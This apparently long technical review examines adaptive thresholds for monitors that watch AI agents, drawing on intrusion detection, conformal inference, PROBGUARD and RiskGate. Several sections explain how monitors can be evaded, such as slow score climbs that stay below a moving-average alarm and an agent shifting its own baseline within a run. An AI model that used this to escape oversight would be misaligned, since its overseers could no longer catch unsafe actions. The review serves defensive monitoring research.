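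The data were simulated event streams for three office workflows, with anomalies added at known points. Two people also labelled 8,400 events collected over two weeks from a real workplace assistant, but the paper gives no separate results for these. Its speed figures are also inconsistent, since it gives the time saved over static thresholds as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across anomaly types but reports savings of 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 seconds for safety violations. The study makes a reasonable case for trying AMDM, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much AMDM would improve monitoring of a real agent.

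### Two comparisons from intrusion detection

Network security researchers compared such methods much earlier. Siris and Papagalou (2004), in *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, studied attacks that fill a server with half-finished connections until it has no room for real users. They counted connection requests in ten-second intervals over two days of real recorded traffic, and added artificial attacks lasting about ten minutes each.

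Both detectors used the same slow moving average (λ = 0.02) as the baseline. The adaptive threshold raised an alarm after four intervals in a row with at least 1.5 times the average number of requests. The other detector kept a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the excess over the average.

| | Adaptive threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks: share of alarms that were wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Strong attacks: average delay | 3.01 intervals | 2.75 intervals |
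| Weak attacks: share of alarms that were wrong | 32% | under 9% |

Both detectors caught every attack. The strong attacks added 250% to normal traffic. The weak ones added 50%, just enough to bring an average interval up to the adaptive threshold. On weak attacks, CUSUM had a precision of more than 91%, against 68% for the adaptive threshold, but it took longer, at 10.25 intervals on average. Siris and Papagalou attribute the difference to memory. The adaptive threshold records only whether each of the last few intervals crossed the line, whereas CUSUM also records by how much. The study shows that a moving baseline and a running total can work together, but since both detectors had a moving baseline, it can't show whether that was better than a fixed one.

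Ali, Al-Shaer and colleagues (2013) compared moving thresholds with fixed ones in *Automated anomaly detector adaptation using adaptive threshold tuning*. Their method predicts what the next anomaly score would be under harmless conditions and sets the threshold from that prediction, so an alarm depends on how far the actual score is from the predicted one. They report considerable and consistent accuracy gains for every detector they tried.

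*Method and system for adaptive anomaly-based intrusion detection* (Khayam and Ali, 2011), an earlier patent application by two of the same researchers, explains the mechanism and reports less uniform results. The method divides the range of scores into bins and learns how often each bin follows each other bin. It uses the most likely next bin to set the next threshold, and adjusts the learned probabilities after each prediction error. Khayam and Ali added this to six existing detectors, three for network traffic and three for activity on a single machine, and tested each on two datasets. A network detector called PHAD, which had very high false alarm rates, improved greatly. Detectors that already suited a dataset hardly improved, although they no longer needed someone to set the threshold by hand. All the detectors were trained on only 1% of the data, so an adaptive threshold probably had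 more to correct than it would in a well-calibrated monitor.

### Correcting the threshold after each mistake

A moving average adjusts the threshold to recent scores, whatever their cause, but another approach adjusts it in response to the monitor's mistakes. Gibbs and Candès developed this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for prediction ranges, such as a range that should contain a stock's volatility on 90% of days. For a monitor with a limit on false alarms, the method works as follows.

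The monitor keeps a collection of scores from safe steps and a working level *ℓ*, and it sets the threshold so that a share *ℓ* of those scores lies above it. After each new safe step it updates the level:

new *ℓ* = *ℓ* + γ × (α − error).

Here α is the target false alarm rate, γ is the step size, and the error is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it raised no alarm. A false alarm lowers the level, which raises the threshold. A safe step without an alarm raises the level and lowers the threshold, but by much less.

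With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, one false alarm lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points (0.01 × 0.95), from 5% to 4.05%. Each quiet step raises it by 0.05 points (0.01 × 0.05), so it takes 19 quiet steps to undo one false alarm. The level stays constant on average only when one safe step in 20 causes a false alarm, which is the 5% target.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these updates. If the false alarm rate stayed above the target, the level would keep falling. But once it drops below zero, the monitor raises no alarms at all, so false alarms stop and the level climbs back. Something similar happens above 100%, where every step triggers an alarm. Because the level can't drift away, the errors must balance out. After *T* safe steps, the gap between the actual false alarm rate and the target is at most

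(max(*ℓ*₁, 1 − *ℓ*₁) + γ) / (*T*γ),

where *ℓ*₁ is the starting level. This holds for any sequence of scores, even one an attacker has chosen.

With a starting level of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 96/*T*. After 100 steps it allows a gap of 96 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. The allowed gap falls to 9.6 points after 1,000 steps and to one point after 9,600. The guarantee therefore applies to a long stream of steps from many runs, and a single agent run is far too short for it.

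A larger step size tightens the bound sooner but makes the threshold jumpier.

| Step size γ | Level after one false alarm | Safe steps until the bound is within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.5% | 19,100 |
| 0.01 | 4.05% | 9,600 |
| 0.1 | −4.5% | 1,050 |

At γ = 0.1, a single false alarm takes the level below zero. The monitor then raises no alarms, even for blatant credential theft, until at least nine more safe steps have passed. At γ = 0.01, the same thing happens after six false alarms in a row. A designer can prevent this by capping the threshold, but then the guarantee no longer holds for every sequence.

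Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. On daily stock prices, including those of Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive ranges stayed close to the 90% target, while the fixed level strayed far from it. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which the fixed level had clearly failed. The adaptive method did well on all 12.

As with a fixed threshold, the limit on false alarms holds even if the scores can't distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones, but the monitor would then catch only about 5% of the unsafe steps.

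### What newer work changes

Several later methods are meant to remove the need to choose one step size. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution*, list four of them, including one that tunes the step size as it runs. They then address another cause of slow adaptation, which is that ordinary adaptive conformal inference doesn't update old prediction errors when the underlying model changes. Jun and Ohn recompute all of these errors whenever new data arrive. Their prediction ranges were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage still close to the target. In a monitor, a narrower range means that smaller deviations trigger an alarm. But the recomputation takes little computing time only for certain kinds of regression, so it would not suit a monitor that relies on a large neural network.

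*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) found that updating the prediction model matters more than how the threshold follows the errors. In simulated data with two abrupt changes and a 90% target, the prediction ranges from a model that gave all past data equal weight covered only 84.4% of outcomes. Giving recent errors more weight in the threshold raised coverage to 89.1%, but made the ranges 72% wider than the benchmark's. When the model also gave less weight to old data, coverage was 90.3% and the ranges were about as narrow as the benchmark's. A threshold that moved in small steps, as in adaptive conformal inference, recovered slowly from the abrupt changes and reached only 87.6% coverage, even with this updated model.

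The same probably applies to monitors based on prediction error. When an agent gets a new underlying model, a moving threshold can bring the false alarm rate back down, but only by allowing larger errors from a predictor that no longer fits the agent. Refitting the predictor, as Dubey did, avoids this.

*Green SARC* (2026) also tests an adaptive bound on agent workloads, but for cost rather than safety. It estimates an upper bound on the cost of an agent's next call and rejects calls that look too expensive. A bound set from short conversations and applied to long ones held 98.8% of the time against a target of 90%, so the gate rejected work it could have allowed. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.02 brought the figure down to 90.0%.

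A threshold that adapts well can hide a problem. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this on questions with ten answer options, where the system returns a set of plausible answers. After a harmful shift towards philosophy questions, a fixed threshold left out the right answer 48.6% of the time. An adaptive threshold left it out 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target, but its sets contained 8.9 of the ten options on average. Because its miss rate barely moved, an operator watching only that rate would not have noticed the shift. The paper therefore uses a separate alarm to test whether performance has broken down.

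An alarm for shifts in the data needs a reference that doesn't adapt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample from before deployment. With the 100-score window, the alarm came on average about 40 steps after an artificial shift. But freezing the reference can increase false alarms. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, they were 5.4 times as frequent until the detector was recalibrated on representative data.

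### Mistakes that nobody sees

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after every step on whether the monitor was right. This is easy to get with stock prices, because the next day's price shows whether the prediction was correct. Leong notes that correct labels for safety classifiers usually don't arrive in real time, and an operator may learn of a drop in accuracy only days or weeks later. For agent monitors, the feedback is also lopsided, because someone may review a step that triggered an alarm and find out whether it was dangerous, but usually nobody reviews the steps that didn't.

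Learning theorists call this apple tasting, since the only way to find out whether an apple is bad is to bite into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies the formal version, in which a learner sees the true label only after predicting "yes". *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most online conformal methods assume the label arrives every time.

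How much this matters depends on which mistake the operator wants to limit. It matters little for false alarms. Reviewers see every false alarm, and if unsafe steps are rare, the monitor can count steps without an alarm as safe and nearly always be correct. The few unsafe steps it miscounts this way make it slightly stricter.

The method fails for misses when nobody checks the steps that the monitor did not flag. Suppose the target is to miss at most 5% of unsafe steps, with a step size of 0.01. The level is now the share of known unsafe scores that fall below the threshold. Each recorded miss lowers the level and makes the monitor stricter, while each catch raises it by 0.05 percentage points and makes the monitor more lenient. Without checks on unflagged steps, the record contains catches but no misses, so the level can only rise. After 900 catches, it has gone from 5% to 50%. The monitor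 may now be missing half of all unsafe steps, although its recorded miss rate is still zero.

The standard remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this for a classifier that predicts when a heuristic labelling rule will disagree with an expert. The method sometimes queries the expert even when the classifier predicts agreement, because wrong predictions of agreement would otherwise go undetected.

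Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that the system never learns whether any of its own decisions was right. They give safety monitoring of language models as an example, where a cheap monitor either decides a case itself or passes it to a person or a stronger model. Their method works like this:

1. Keep a list of candidate thresholds, each with a weight.
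2. Pass a small random share of cases to the stronger judge and learn the true label.
3. Work out which candidates would have been right on those cases, and adjust their weights. Each checked case counts for more the rarer the checks are, because it stands in for all the unchecked ones.
4. On all other cases, pick a threshold at random according to the weights.

For *T* cases, the method checks a share of about *T*^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 cases or 1% of a million. Its expected coverage may fall short of the chosen level, but the bound on that shortfall shrinks at the same rate. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly when to check cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. The proof assumes that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it covers a hostile sequence but not an attacker who watches the monitor and reacts.

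Random checks also take many reviews to find rare misses. Suppose one run in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor catches 90% of them. In a million runs, it misses ten. Checking 1% of the silent runs means about 10,000 reviews, with less than a one-in-ten chance of finding any of those misses. An operator can do better by checking high-scoring silent runs more often and giving each a smaller weight in the estimate, if the scores are informative and every run keeps some chance of selection.

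*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also saves labels, by combining a small number of human labels with a model's predictions to detect a harmful rise in a deployed model's error rate. In a question-answering test, the method raised the alarm sooner on average and kept false alarms below the 15% target throughout.

### Why a constant alarm rate loosens the monitor

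An operator can avoid the need for labels altogether by controlling the total number of alarms, which is always known. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, uses such a rule in a framework for large groups of interacting agents. The monitor feeds a measure of bad group behaviour, such as inequality or collusion, into a CUSUM. After each step it adjusts the CUSUM's limit *h*:

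new *h* = *h* + η × (alarm − α),

where the alarm counts as 1 or 0, α is the desired alarm rate and η is a step size that shrinks over time. An alarm raises the limit and a quiet step lowers it a little, so the alarm rate settles at α. In simulations with deliberately disruptive agents, the median detection delay was 71 steps.

Implementations should use the update from the paper's algorithm listing, because the formula in its theoretical analysis has the wrong sign. With that formula, each step without an alarm raises the threshold, which makes alarms less likely on later steps, and the monitor can end up never raising one again.

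Even with the correct sign, the rule controls all alarms and not just false ones. Alqithami proves that the long-run false alarm rate equals α on the assumption that nothing is wrong. When something is wrong, correct alarms use up the same allowance. With *b*, *d* and *f* as in the formula for precision (base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate), but counted per step:

alarm rate = *b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*.

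Any useful monitor has a higher *d* than *f*, so the alarm rate goes up when trouble becomes more common. To bring it back to α, the monitor has to raise its threshold, which lowers both *d* and *f*.

The table shows the effect when the alarm rate stays at 5%. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for safe steps and on 2 for unsafe steps, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Share of unsafe steps | Threshold | Unsafe steps caught | False alarm rate | Unsafe steps missed per 10,000 steps |
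|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.70 | 62% | 4.4% | 38 |
| 5% | 1.95 | 52% | 2.5% | 241 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 24% | 0.3% | 1,527 |

Precision rises from 12% to 95%, so the people who review the alarms may think the monitor has improved, even though it misses 40 times as many unsafe steps. If 20% of steps are unsafe and the monitor can raise alarms on only 5% of steps, it catches at most a quarter of the unsafe ones, even with perfect scores. Bayes' rule implies that the threshold should be lowered instead.

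The moving-average threshold has the same weakness, though less obviously. If the distribution of scores keeps roughly the same shape while its average and spread change, the share of steps above *m* + *k*√*v* stays constant, whether the scores rose because of a harmless update or because more agents are misbehaving.

Holding the number of alarms steady is still useful in practice, because reviewers can only read so many. *An adaptive automatically tuning intrusion detection system* limits its output to what the operator can handle and retunes its detection model when the operator reports a false prediction. It is safer to limit only the alarms that go to people and leave automatic blocking on a separate threshold. The operator should also count how many steps cross a fixed threshold. If that count doubles while the number of alarms stays the same, the adaptive rule is suppressing alarms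 that its earlier threshold would have raised.

### How quickly a baseline should move in practice

Cloud providers have started to recommend adaptive baselines for agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how many reasoning steps it takes, which tools it picks and how often it hands a task to a person. AWS then recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a monitor whose baseline is frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS considers static thresholds useful for catching obvious breakages but not enough to catch gradual changes.

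These baselines move far more slowly than AMDM's. With λ = 0.25, a moving average covers half the distance to a new level in two or three updates, so an agent can shift its own baseline within a single run. A baseline built from weeks of data and updated once a week stays the same during the run, so a short burst of bad behaviour cannot loosen the threshold meant to catch it. However, it also adapts more slowly to harmless changes. If a tool update raises every score, false alarms may continue for a week or more unless someone resets the baseline by hand. AWS suggests showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard, which would help the operator recognise this.

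## Being stricter when more is at stake

Risk scores and adaptive baselines both depend on what the agent has already done. A threshold can also depend on how much harm the agent could do next. Suppose a step has an anomaly score of 0.6. If the agent can only read files in a test folder, a miss would do little harm and the monitor can let the step pass. If the agent has the password to a production database, the same step may deserve a review, even though the agent's past is no more suspicious. Under the Bayesian rule, weaker evidence is enough for an alarm when a miss would do more harm.

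### A threshold that follows a schedule

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) shows how such a threshold should change over time. Its example is a water network, where falsified sensor readings do more damage in hours of high demand. In the paper's game model, the defender first sets a threshold for every hour of the day. The attacker, who knows all the thresholds in advance, starts the attack at the hour when it will do the most damage and continues until the monitor detects it.

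The defender tries to minimise

loss = *C*_d·*N* + *C*·Σ *f*(*h*_k) + Σ *D*(*k*).

The first term is the cost of changing the monitor's threshold *N* times, at *C*_d per change. The second is the cost of false alarms summed over the whole day, where *f*(*h*_k) is the false alarm rate at the threshold for hour *k* and *C* is the cost of investigating one false alarm. The third is the damage *D*(*k*) in each hour from the start of the attack until the monitor detects it.

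For a fixed threshold, *N* is zero. The defender goes through the possible detection delays, finds the worst starting hour for each, and picks the delay with the lowest total loss. A time-varying threshold takes more work:

1. Set a ceiling on the damage that any attack may do.
2. Working backwards from the last hour, find the schedule with the lowest cost of false alarms and threshold changes that keeps every possible attack under the ceiling.
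3. Repeat this for every possible ceiling, and choose the one for which the ceiling plus the cost of its schedule is lowest.

The computation is quick for 24 hourly steps, but in the worst case its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of steps. A schedule for an agent run with hundreds of steps would need a short list of allowed thresholds or longer time blocks.

With a false alarm cost of 8, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours, and the attacker starts at hour 9. The best time-varying threshold, with a cost of 10 per change, is very lenient until hour 11. It then drops so far that the detection delay is one hour, and rises again in the late afternoon to a delay of three hours. The published totals imply this breakdown:

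| Part of the loss | Fixed threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold changes | 0 | 20 |
| False alarms | 83 | 80 |
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 |
| Total | 182 | 139 |

Ghafouri and colleagues present the time-varying threshold mainly as a way to avoid false alarms in quiet hours. In this example, the defender still spends almost as much on false alarms as before, but has them in the hours when early detection matters most. If each change of threshold costs 45 or more, the best schedule is a fixed threshold. Changing the threshold in a software monitor costs far less, although someone still has to know the false alarm rate at each setting.

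The figures are only an illustration. The fixed threshold's false alarm rate works out to about 43% of all hours, which few operators would accept. The damage of 39 also looks too low. Under the paper's detection rule, an attack that starts at night continues until the threshold drops at hour 12. Every such attack could stay within 39 only if the hourly damage was tiny through the night or fell sharply in the middle of the midday peak.

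This threshold is useful mainly because it follows a schedule of possible damage, which the attacker in the model cannot alter. The attacker can't loosen it by making bad behaviour look normal or by waiting for old evidence to decay. The attacker can wait for a lenient hour, but an attack then does little damage before the threshold drops again.

An agent monitor could follow a similar schedule and be stricter during a payment run or a software release. The stakes also depend on the agent's permissions, which the agent can change by obtaining new credentials. The monitor should therefore read those permissions from the system that grants them rather than from the text the agent reads, which an attacker may have written.

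### When the stakes and the evidence both change

The water network's schedule is set before the day begins. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) instead recalculate the threshold whenever new sensor data arrive. Their monitor estimates the probability that a bridge will fail within a set period and recommends closing it if that probability reaches the threshold. To choose the threshold, the monitor simulates many possible futures and finds the value with the lowest average cost, counting rebuilding, deaths and traffic detours. When the researchers raised the cost of a collapse relative to the cost of detours, the threshold fell and the warning came earlier.

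On data from a Swedish railway bridge with a cracked steel member, a threshold chosen at the start and never changed had an expected cost of €3.31 million. Recalculating the threshold reduced the expected cost to €1.29 million, and the warning came in month 24 instead of month 50 or later. However, the recalculated threshold had an unfair advantage, because at each decision the simulation used the next five sets of real sensor readings, which a real monitor would not yet have.

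Li and colleagues also prove that recalculating can't raise the expected cost, because keeping the old threshold is always one of the options. The proof assumes that the models of wear, costs and future readings are correct. Bridge engineers have equations for crack growth and prices for detours. An agent's operator would have to estimate the chance of harm and its cost from much less information.

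### Watching most closely where a violation is near

A monitor can also respond to predicted danger by checking more events. Monitoring slows a program down, so in time-critical systems the monitor may run only part of the time and miss events in between. *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) uses prediction to decide where to use a limited amount of monitoring.

They tested the method on Btrfs, a Linux file system, with the rule that a thread must hold a lock before it touches certain shared data. If monitoring was off for a moment, the thread may have released the lock unseen. The monitor handles this in three steps:

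1. It estimates the hidden state. A hidden Markov model, learned from 1,000 complete runs, gives the probability that the program is in each of three internal states and how likely each state is to produce each event. The monitor uses these probabilities to fill in the gaps.
2. It predicts how near a violation is. For each combination of program state and rule state, it looks up the expected number of steps until the rule is broken. The inverse of this number is the criticality, so an object four steps from a violation scores 0.25 and one a hundred steps away scores 0.01.
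3. It gives full monitoring to the object with the highest criticality in each thread, using a feature of the processor that reports every access to a chosen memory location. The other objects share what is left.

The researchers inserted a faulty access and measured how often the monitor's estimated probability of an error exceeded 0.8. This threshold stayed fixed, and only the amount of monitoring changed.

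| Share of function calls monitored | No object fully monitored | One chosen at random | The one nearest a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 57% | 50% |
| 75% | 31% | 69% | 79% |
| 85% | 34% | 72% | 85% |

Most of the improvement came from monitoring one object fully, regardless of which one. Most threads had only two objects to choose from, so a random choice was often right. Choosing by criticality added 10 to 13 percentage points at the higher monitoring levels but lost 7 at the lowest, where the monitor had the least information for its predictions. At 75%, it also cut the average number of false alarms in an error-free run from 36 to 17. At 85%, each method produced more than 5,400 false alarms, and Bartocci and colleagues could not yet explain why.

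*Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) reports that calculating the state estimate live often took more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events, so the Btrfs monitor looks up values computed in advance. A later version checks part of the program's state at the end of each gap, which takes little computation and narrows down what may have happened.

An operator with many agents and one expensive reviewing model has a similar problem. The operator could use a cheap monitor to check every run and assign the reviewing model to the runs closest to an irreversible action. After a stretch of unreviewed steps, quickly checking which files have changed and which credentials the agent holds would serve the same purpose as checking the program's state.

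### Predicting harm with a Markov chain

*PROBGUARD*, the early-warning monitor by Wang and Wei, applies this kind of prediction to language-model agents. An expert lists the yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. The monitor uses counts of past moves between these states to build a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. It intervenes if the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a fixed limit.

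A chain with three states is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose past runs of a coding agent gave these probabilities for each step:

| Current state | Next: ordinary work | Next: holding production credentials | Next: production data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Holding production credentials | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Production data deleted | 0% | 0% | 100% |

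An agent that holds the credentials has a 10% chance of deleting the data at the next step. The chance within two steps is 16%, made up of 10% at the first step and 60% × 10% = 6% for keeping the credentials and deleting the data at the second. An agent doing ordinary work must first obtain the credentials, so its chance within two steps is 10% × 10% = 1%. Each further step repeats the calculation:

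risk within *n* steps = sum over next states of (probability of moving there × risk from there within *n* − 1 steps),

where the risk from the unsafe state is always 100%. Within five steps, the risk is 25% for an agent with the credentials and 6% for one without them. With a limit of 20%, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the agent obtains the credentials, whether its earlier steps looked suspicious or perfectly ordinary.

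The calculation needs either a time limit or a state for finished tasks. This chain has no safe end state and no way back from deletion, so over an unlimited number of steps the risk would be 100% from every state.

The estimates are also unreliable for rare states. *PROBGUARD* adds one to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from past runs don't get a probability of zero. If the agent held the credentials only three times in past runs and never deleted anything, the estimated risk per step would be (0 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 17%. A rare state can therefore look dangerous just because there is little data on it. For driving, Wang and Wei use the raw frequencies instead, which can understate the risk because an accident that never occurred in the data gets a probability of zero.

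### Early warnings and their price

Wang and Wei state the limit as a minimum probability of staying safe, so their threshold of 0.3 allows a risk of up to 70%. They tested *PROBGUARD* on seven driving scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, and on safe drives in six other scenarios. The driving software combined neural networks with hand-written rules and contained no language model.

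| Maximum risk allowed | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarm rate on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 30% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The longest warning came from a setting that also flagged every safe drive, so its length is little evidence that the monitor can predict accidents. At the setting without false alarms, the warning came less than a second before the accident in three of the seven scenarios. In one of these, it came 0.01 seconds before, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for each check.

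*PROBGUARD* usually warned earlier than REDriver, an existing monitor that measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. But the comparison doesn't include false alarm rates for REDriver, so the two may have been set to different levels of strictness.

The second test used a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, on simulated household tasks. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent replan.

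| Response | Maximum risk allowed | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and replan | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs made the agent much safer, but the monitor was not very good at choosing which runs to stop. The first row adds up to 100%, which suggests that every unmonitored run was either unsafe or completed. If so, a limit of 70% prevented 11.5 unsafe runs in every 100 but also stopped 10.4 runs that would have completed the task, so about 52% of the stopped runs would have been unsafe. The same calculation gives 51%, 48% and 44% for the stricter limits. Stopping runs at random would have given 41%.

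Warning the agent worked much better. It prevented about 27 unsafe runs in every 100, but the agent completed 12 fewer tasks. A false alarm does less harm when the agent can continue, as it can after the milder responses in a system of graded risk levels.

More data might improve the predictions, because each chain came from only 30 past runs. Wang and Wei calculate that the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For the household chains, they consider a stricter guarantee, which would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If an agent that has just read planted instructions is more likely to misuse its credentials, and no fact records what it has read, the chain gives it the same risk as any other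 agent with those credentials. A risk score would record that the agent had read them, so the two kinds of context state can complement each other.

### A margin for unobserved risk

*PROBGUARD* can estimate only the dangers that its states describe. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose requiring a larger safety margin when the monitor has reason to think that it is missing something. Their rule allows an action only if

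*S* ≥ *B* + ε.

*S* is the evidence that the agent is acting normally, *B* is an estimated upper bound on the risk that is not visible in a single action, and ε is a fixed extra margin. Suppose *S* is 0.80 and ε is 0.10. When *B* is 0.30, *S* must be at least *B* + ε = 0.40, so the action passes. If *B* later rises to 0.75, *S* must be at least 0.85, so the monitor blocks the same action.

*B* has three parts. The first is drift, or how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from its usual mix. The second is bias, such as blocking one group of customers more often than others. The third covers sequences of actions that look harmless individually, such as several payments each just below an approval limit.

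The formula expresses the idea, but their software, RiskGate, never adds up the three parts. It runs separate checks for drift, forbidden patterns and other problems, and blocks an action if any blocking check fails. It also calculates a health index, a weighted average of how far drift, bias and the stability of its own settings are from their limits. When the index gets too low or seems about to, RiskGate tightens its thresholds.

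RiskGate's automatic controller can only make thresholds stricter or stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary argue that a wrongly blocked action can be put right later, whereas leaked data or a completed fraud often can't. If the monitor becomes too strict, a person has to loosen it, although a separate component that learns thresholds from past outcomes can also slowly make them more lenient.

Marín and Chaudhary work through two invented cases by hand but have not measured RiskGate's detection rate or false alarm rate. In the first case, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to one account to stay below a $5,000 approval limit. After four transfers, drift is 0.002 against a threshold of 0.085, and the health index has hardly moved. A rule for repeated transfers just under the limit blocks the fifth, after $19,200 has gone, although the pattern in the rule matched at the third transfer.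 The drift estimate contributed nothing, and a fixed rule that tracks recent transfers would have been enough.

In the second case, a loan agent gradually starts to block applicants from a minority group more often than others. After 300 applications the gap is 15.6 percentage points, and it will pass the 25-point limit after another 181. The health index predicts trouble only after about 1,220 more applications, because bias makes up just 30% of it and the other two measures are healthy. RiskGate acts at application 300, but only because the gap has exceeded a preset target. This simple threshold on the one worsening measure gave the useful warning, about 100 applications before a standard significance test would have.

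## How the monitor's memory drifts or is manipulated, and how to limit it

A monitor's context state can drift without an attacker. If an agent's behaviour gets slightly worse at every step, an adaptive baseline shifts with it, and the monitor may never raise an alarm. An attacker can also cause this gradual decline deliberately.

### A slow climb without an alarm

The moving-average threshold discussed earlier gives each new score a weight of λ and has a limit of *k* standard deviations. We assume that the score rises by *s* at each step and, to simplify the calculation, that the standard deviation σ stays fixed.

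Each update closes a share λ of the gap between the score and the average, and the next step adds *s* to what is left:

new gap = (1 − λ) × gap + *s*.

The gap between the score and the average stops growing once λ × gap equals *s*, so the average lags the score by *s*/λ. A climb slower than *k*λσ per step therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, however long it lasts.

With λ = 0.05 and a limit of three standard deviations, any climb below 0.15 standard deviations per step raises no alarm. Suppose ordinary scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The score can then rise by 0.0074 per step and reach 0.94 after 100 steps without an alarm. A fixed threshold of 0.35 would have raised an alarm at step 21.

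Real scores also vary from step to step, which makes an innocent drift easier to spot. At half the critical slope, the average lags behind the scores by 1.5 standard deviations, and about 7% of steps cross the threshold by chance, compared with 0.15% without drift. An attacker who can keep the scores smooth avoids the extra alarms.

The problem looks worse if the standard deviation also adapts, because the climb itself counts as variation. If the mean and standard deviation update with the same weight, a smooth climb of about one original standard deviation per step stays just under the threshold. In the example, the score could go from 0.20 to 0.95 in 15 steps.

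Lowering the weight λ to 0.01, with a fixed standard deviation, reduces the critical slope to 0.03 standard deviations per step, so the monitor can detect slower climbs. However, the average then needs 69 steps instead of 14 to get halfway to a new level after a harmless update. The monitor can also feed deviations from the moving average into a CUSUM. With the usual *k* of 0.5, the sum grows whenever the average lags by more than half a standard deviation, so at λ = 0.05 it eventually detects any climb steeper than 0.025 standard deviations per step.

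### Prediction error in simulated robots

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measured how fast sensor readings have to drift before a monitor based on prediction error raises an alarm. The agents were four simulated walking robots. For each one, a neural network learned to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. After 300 clean steps, Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings for the remaining 700 steps. The test covered 16 drift rates, with 80 runs for each combination of settings. Of the three kinds of detector tested, one tracked a smoothed average of the prediction error, one tracked its variance, and one flagged individual large errors.

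For every detector, the detection rate rose from almost zero to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. The position of that range depended on the detector's settings and on the robot. On one robot, it moved from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, more than a tenfold change.

Better predictions did not make the detectors more sensitive. A larger network made smaller errors, but the boundary stayed where it was because the main detector divides each error by the usual spread of errors, which shrinks too. The robot with the most accurate predictions even had the highest boundary. An operator therefore can't judge a monitor's sensitivity from the accuracy of its prediction model and has to inject drift and measure the response.

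All of Hong's detectors used the 300 clean steps as a frozen baseline. Slow drifts went undetected because the run ended before the error stood out, not because the baseline adapted to them. Longer runs would probably have lowered the boundary.

Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a 100-step cycle. No detector reliably caught it at any strength. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out, but that can't be the full explanation, because the prediction error is squared and one detector looks for individual large errors. The difference is partly due to size, since at the same setting the steady drift ended the run 700 times as large as the cycle's peak. But the strongest cycles were larger than some steady drifts that the detectors caught, so misbehaviour that comes and goes is worth testing separately.

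One robot, a one-legged hopper, often fell over before any alarm. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper is fragile and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift. But Dubey also found too little time for detection in agent runs that had few steps left after trouble began, and no change to the monitor's memory solves this problem.

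The detectors also raised false alarms. On another robot, they did so in 12% to 44% of runs with practically no drift, and a CUSUM did so in more than 95%. Hong concludes that CUSUM is unsuited to prediction error, but that seems too strong. Dubey set the limit for a CUSUM on prediction error from healthy runs and got far fewer false alarms, so the limit may have caused Hong's. It's unclear how much of this carries over from sensor readings to the text and tool calls of a language-model agent.

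### Steering a detector that learns from what it accepts

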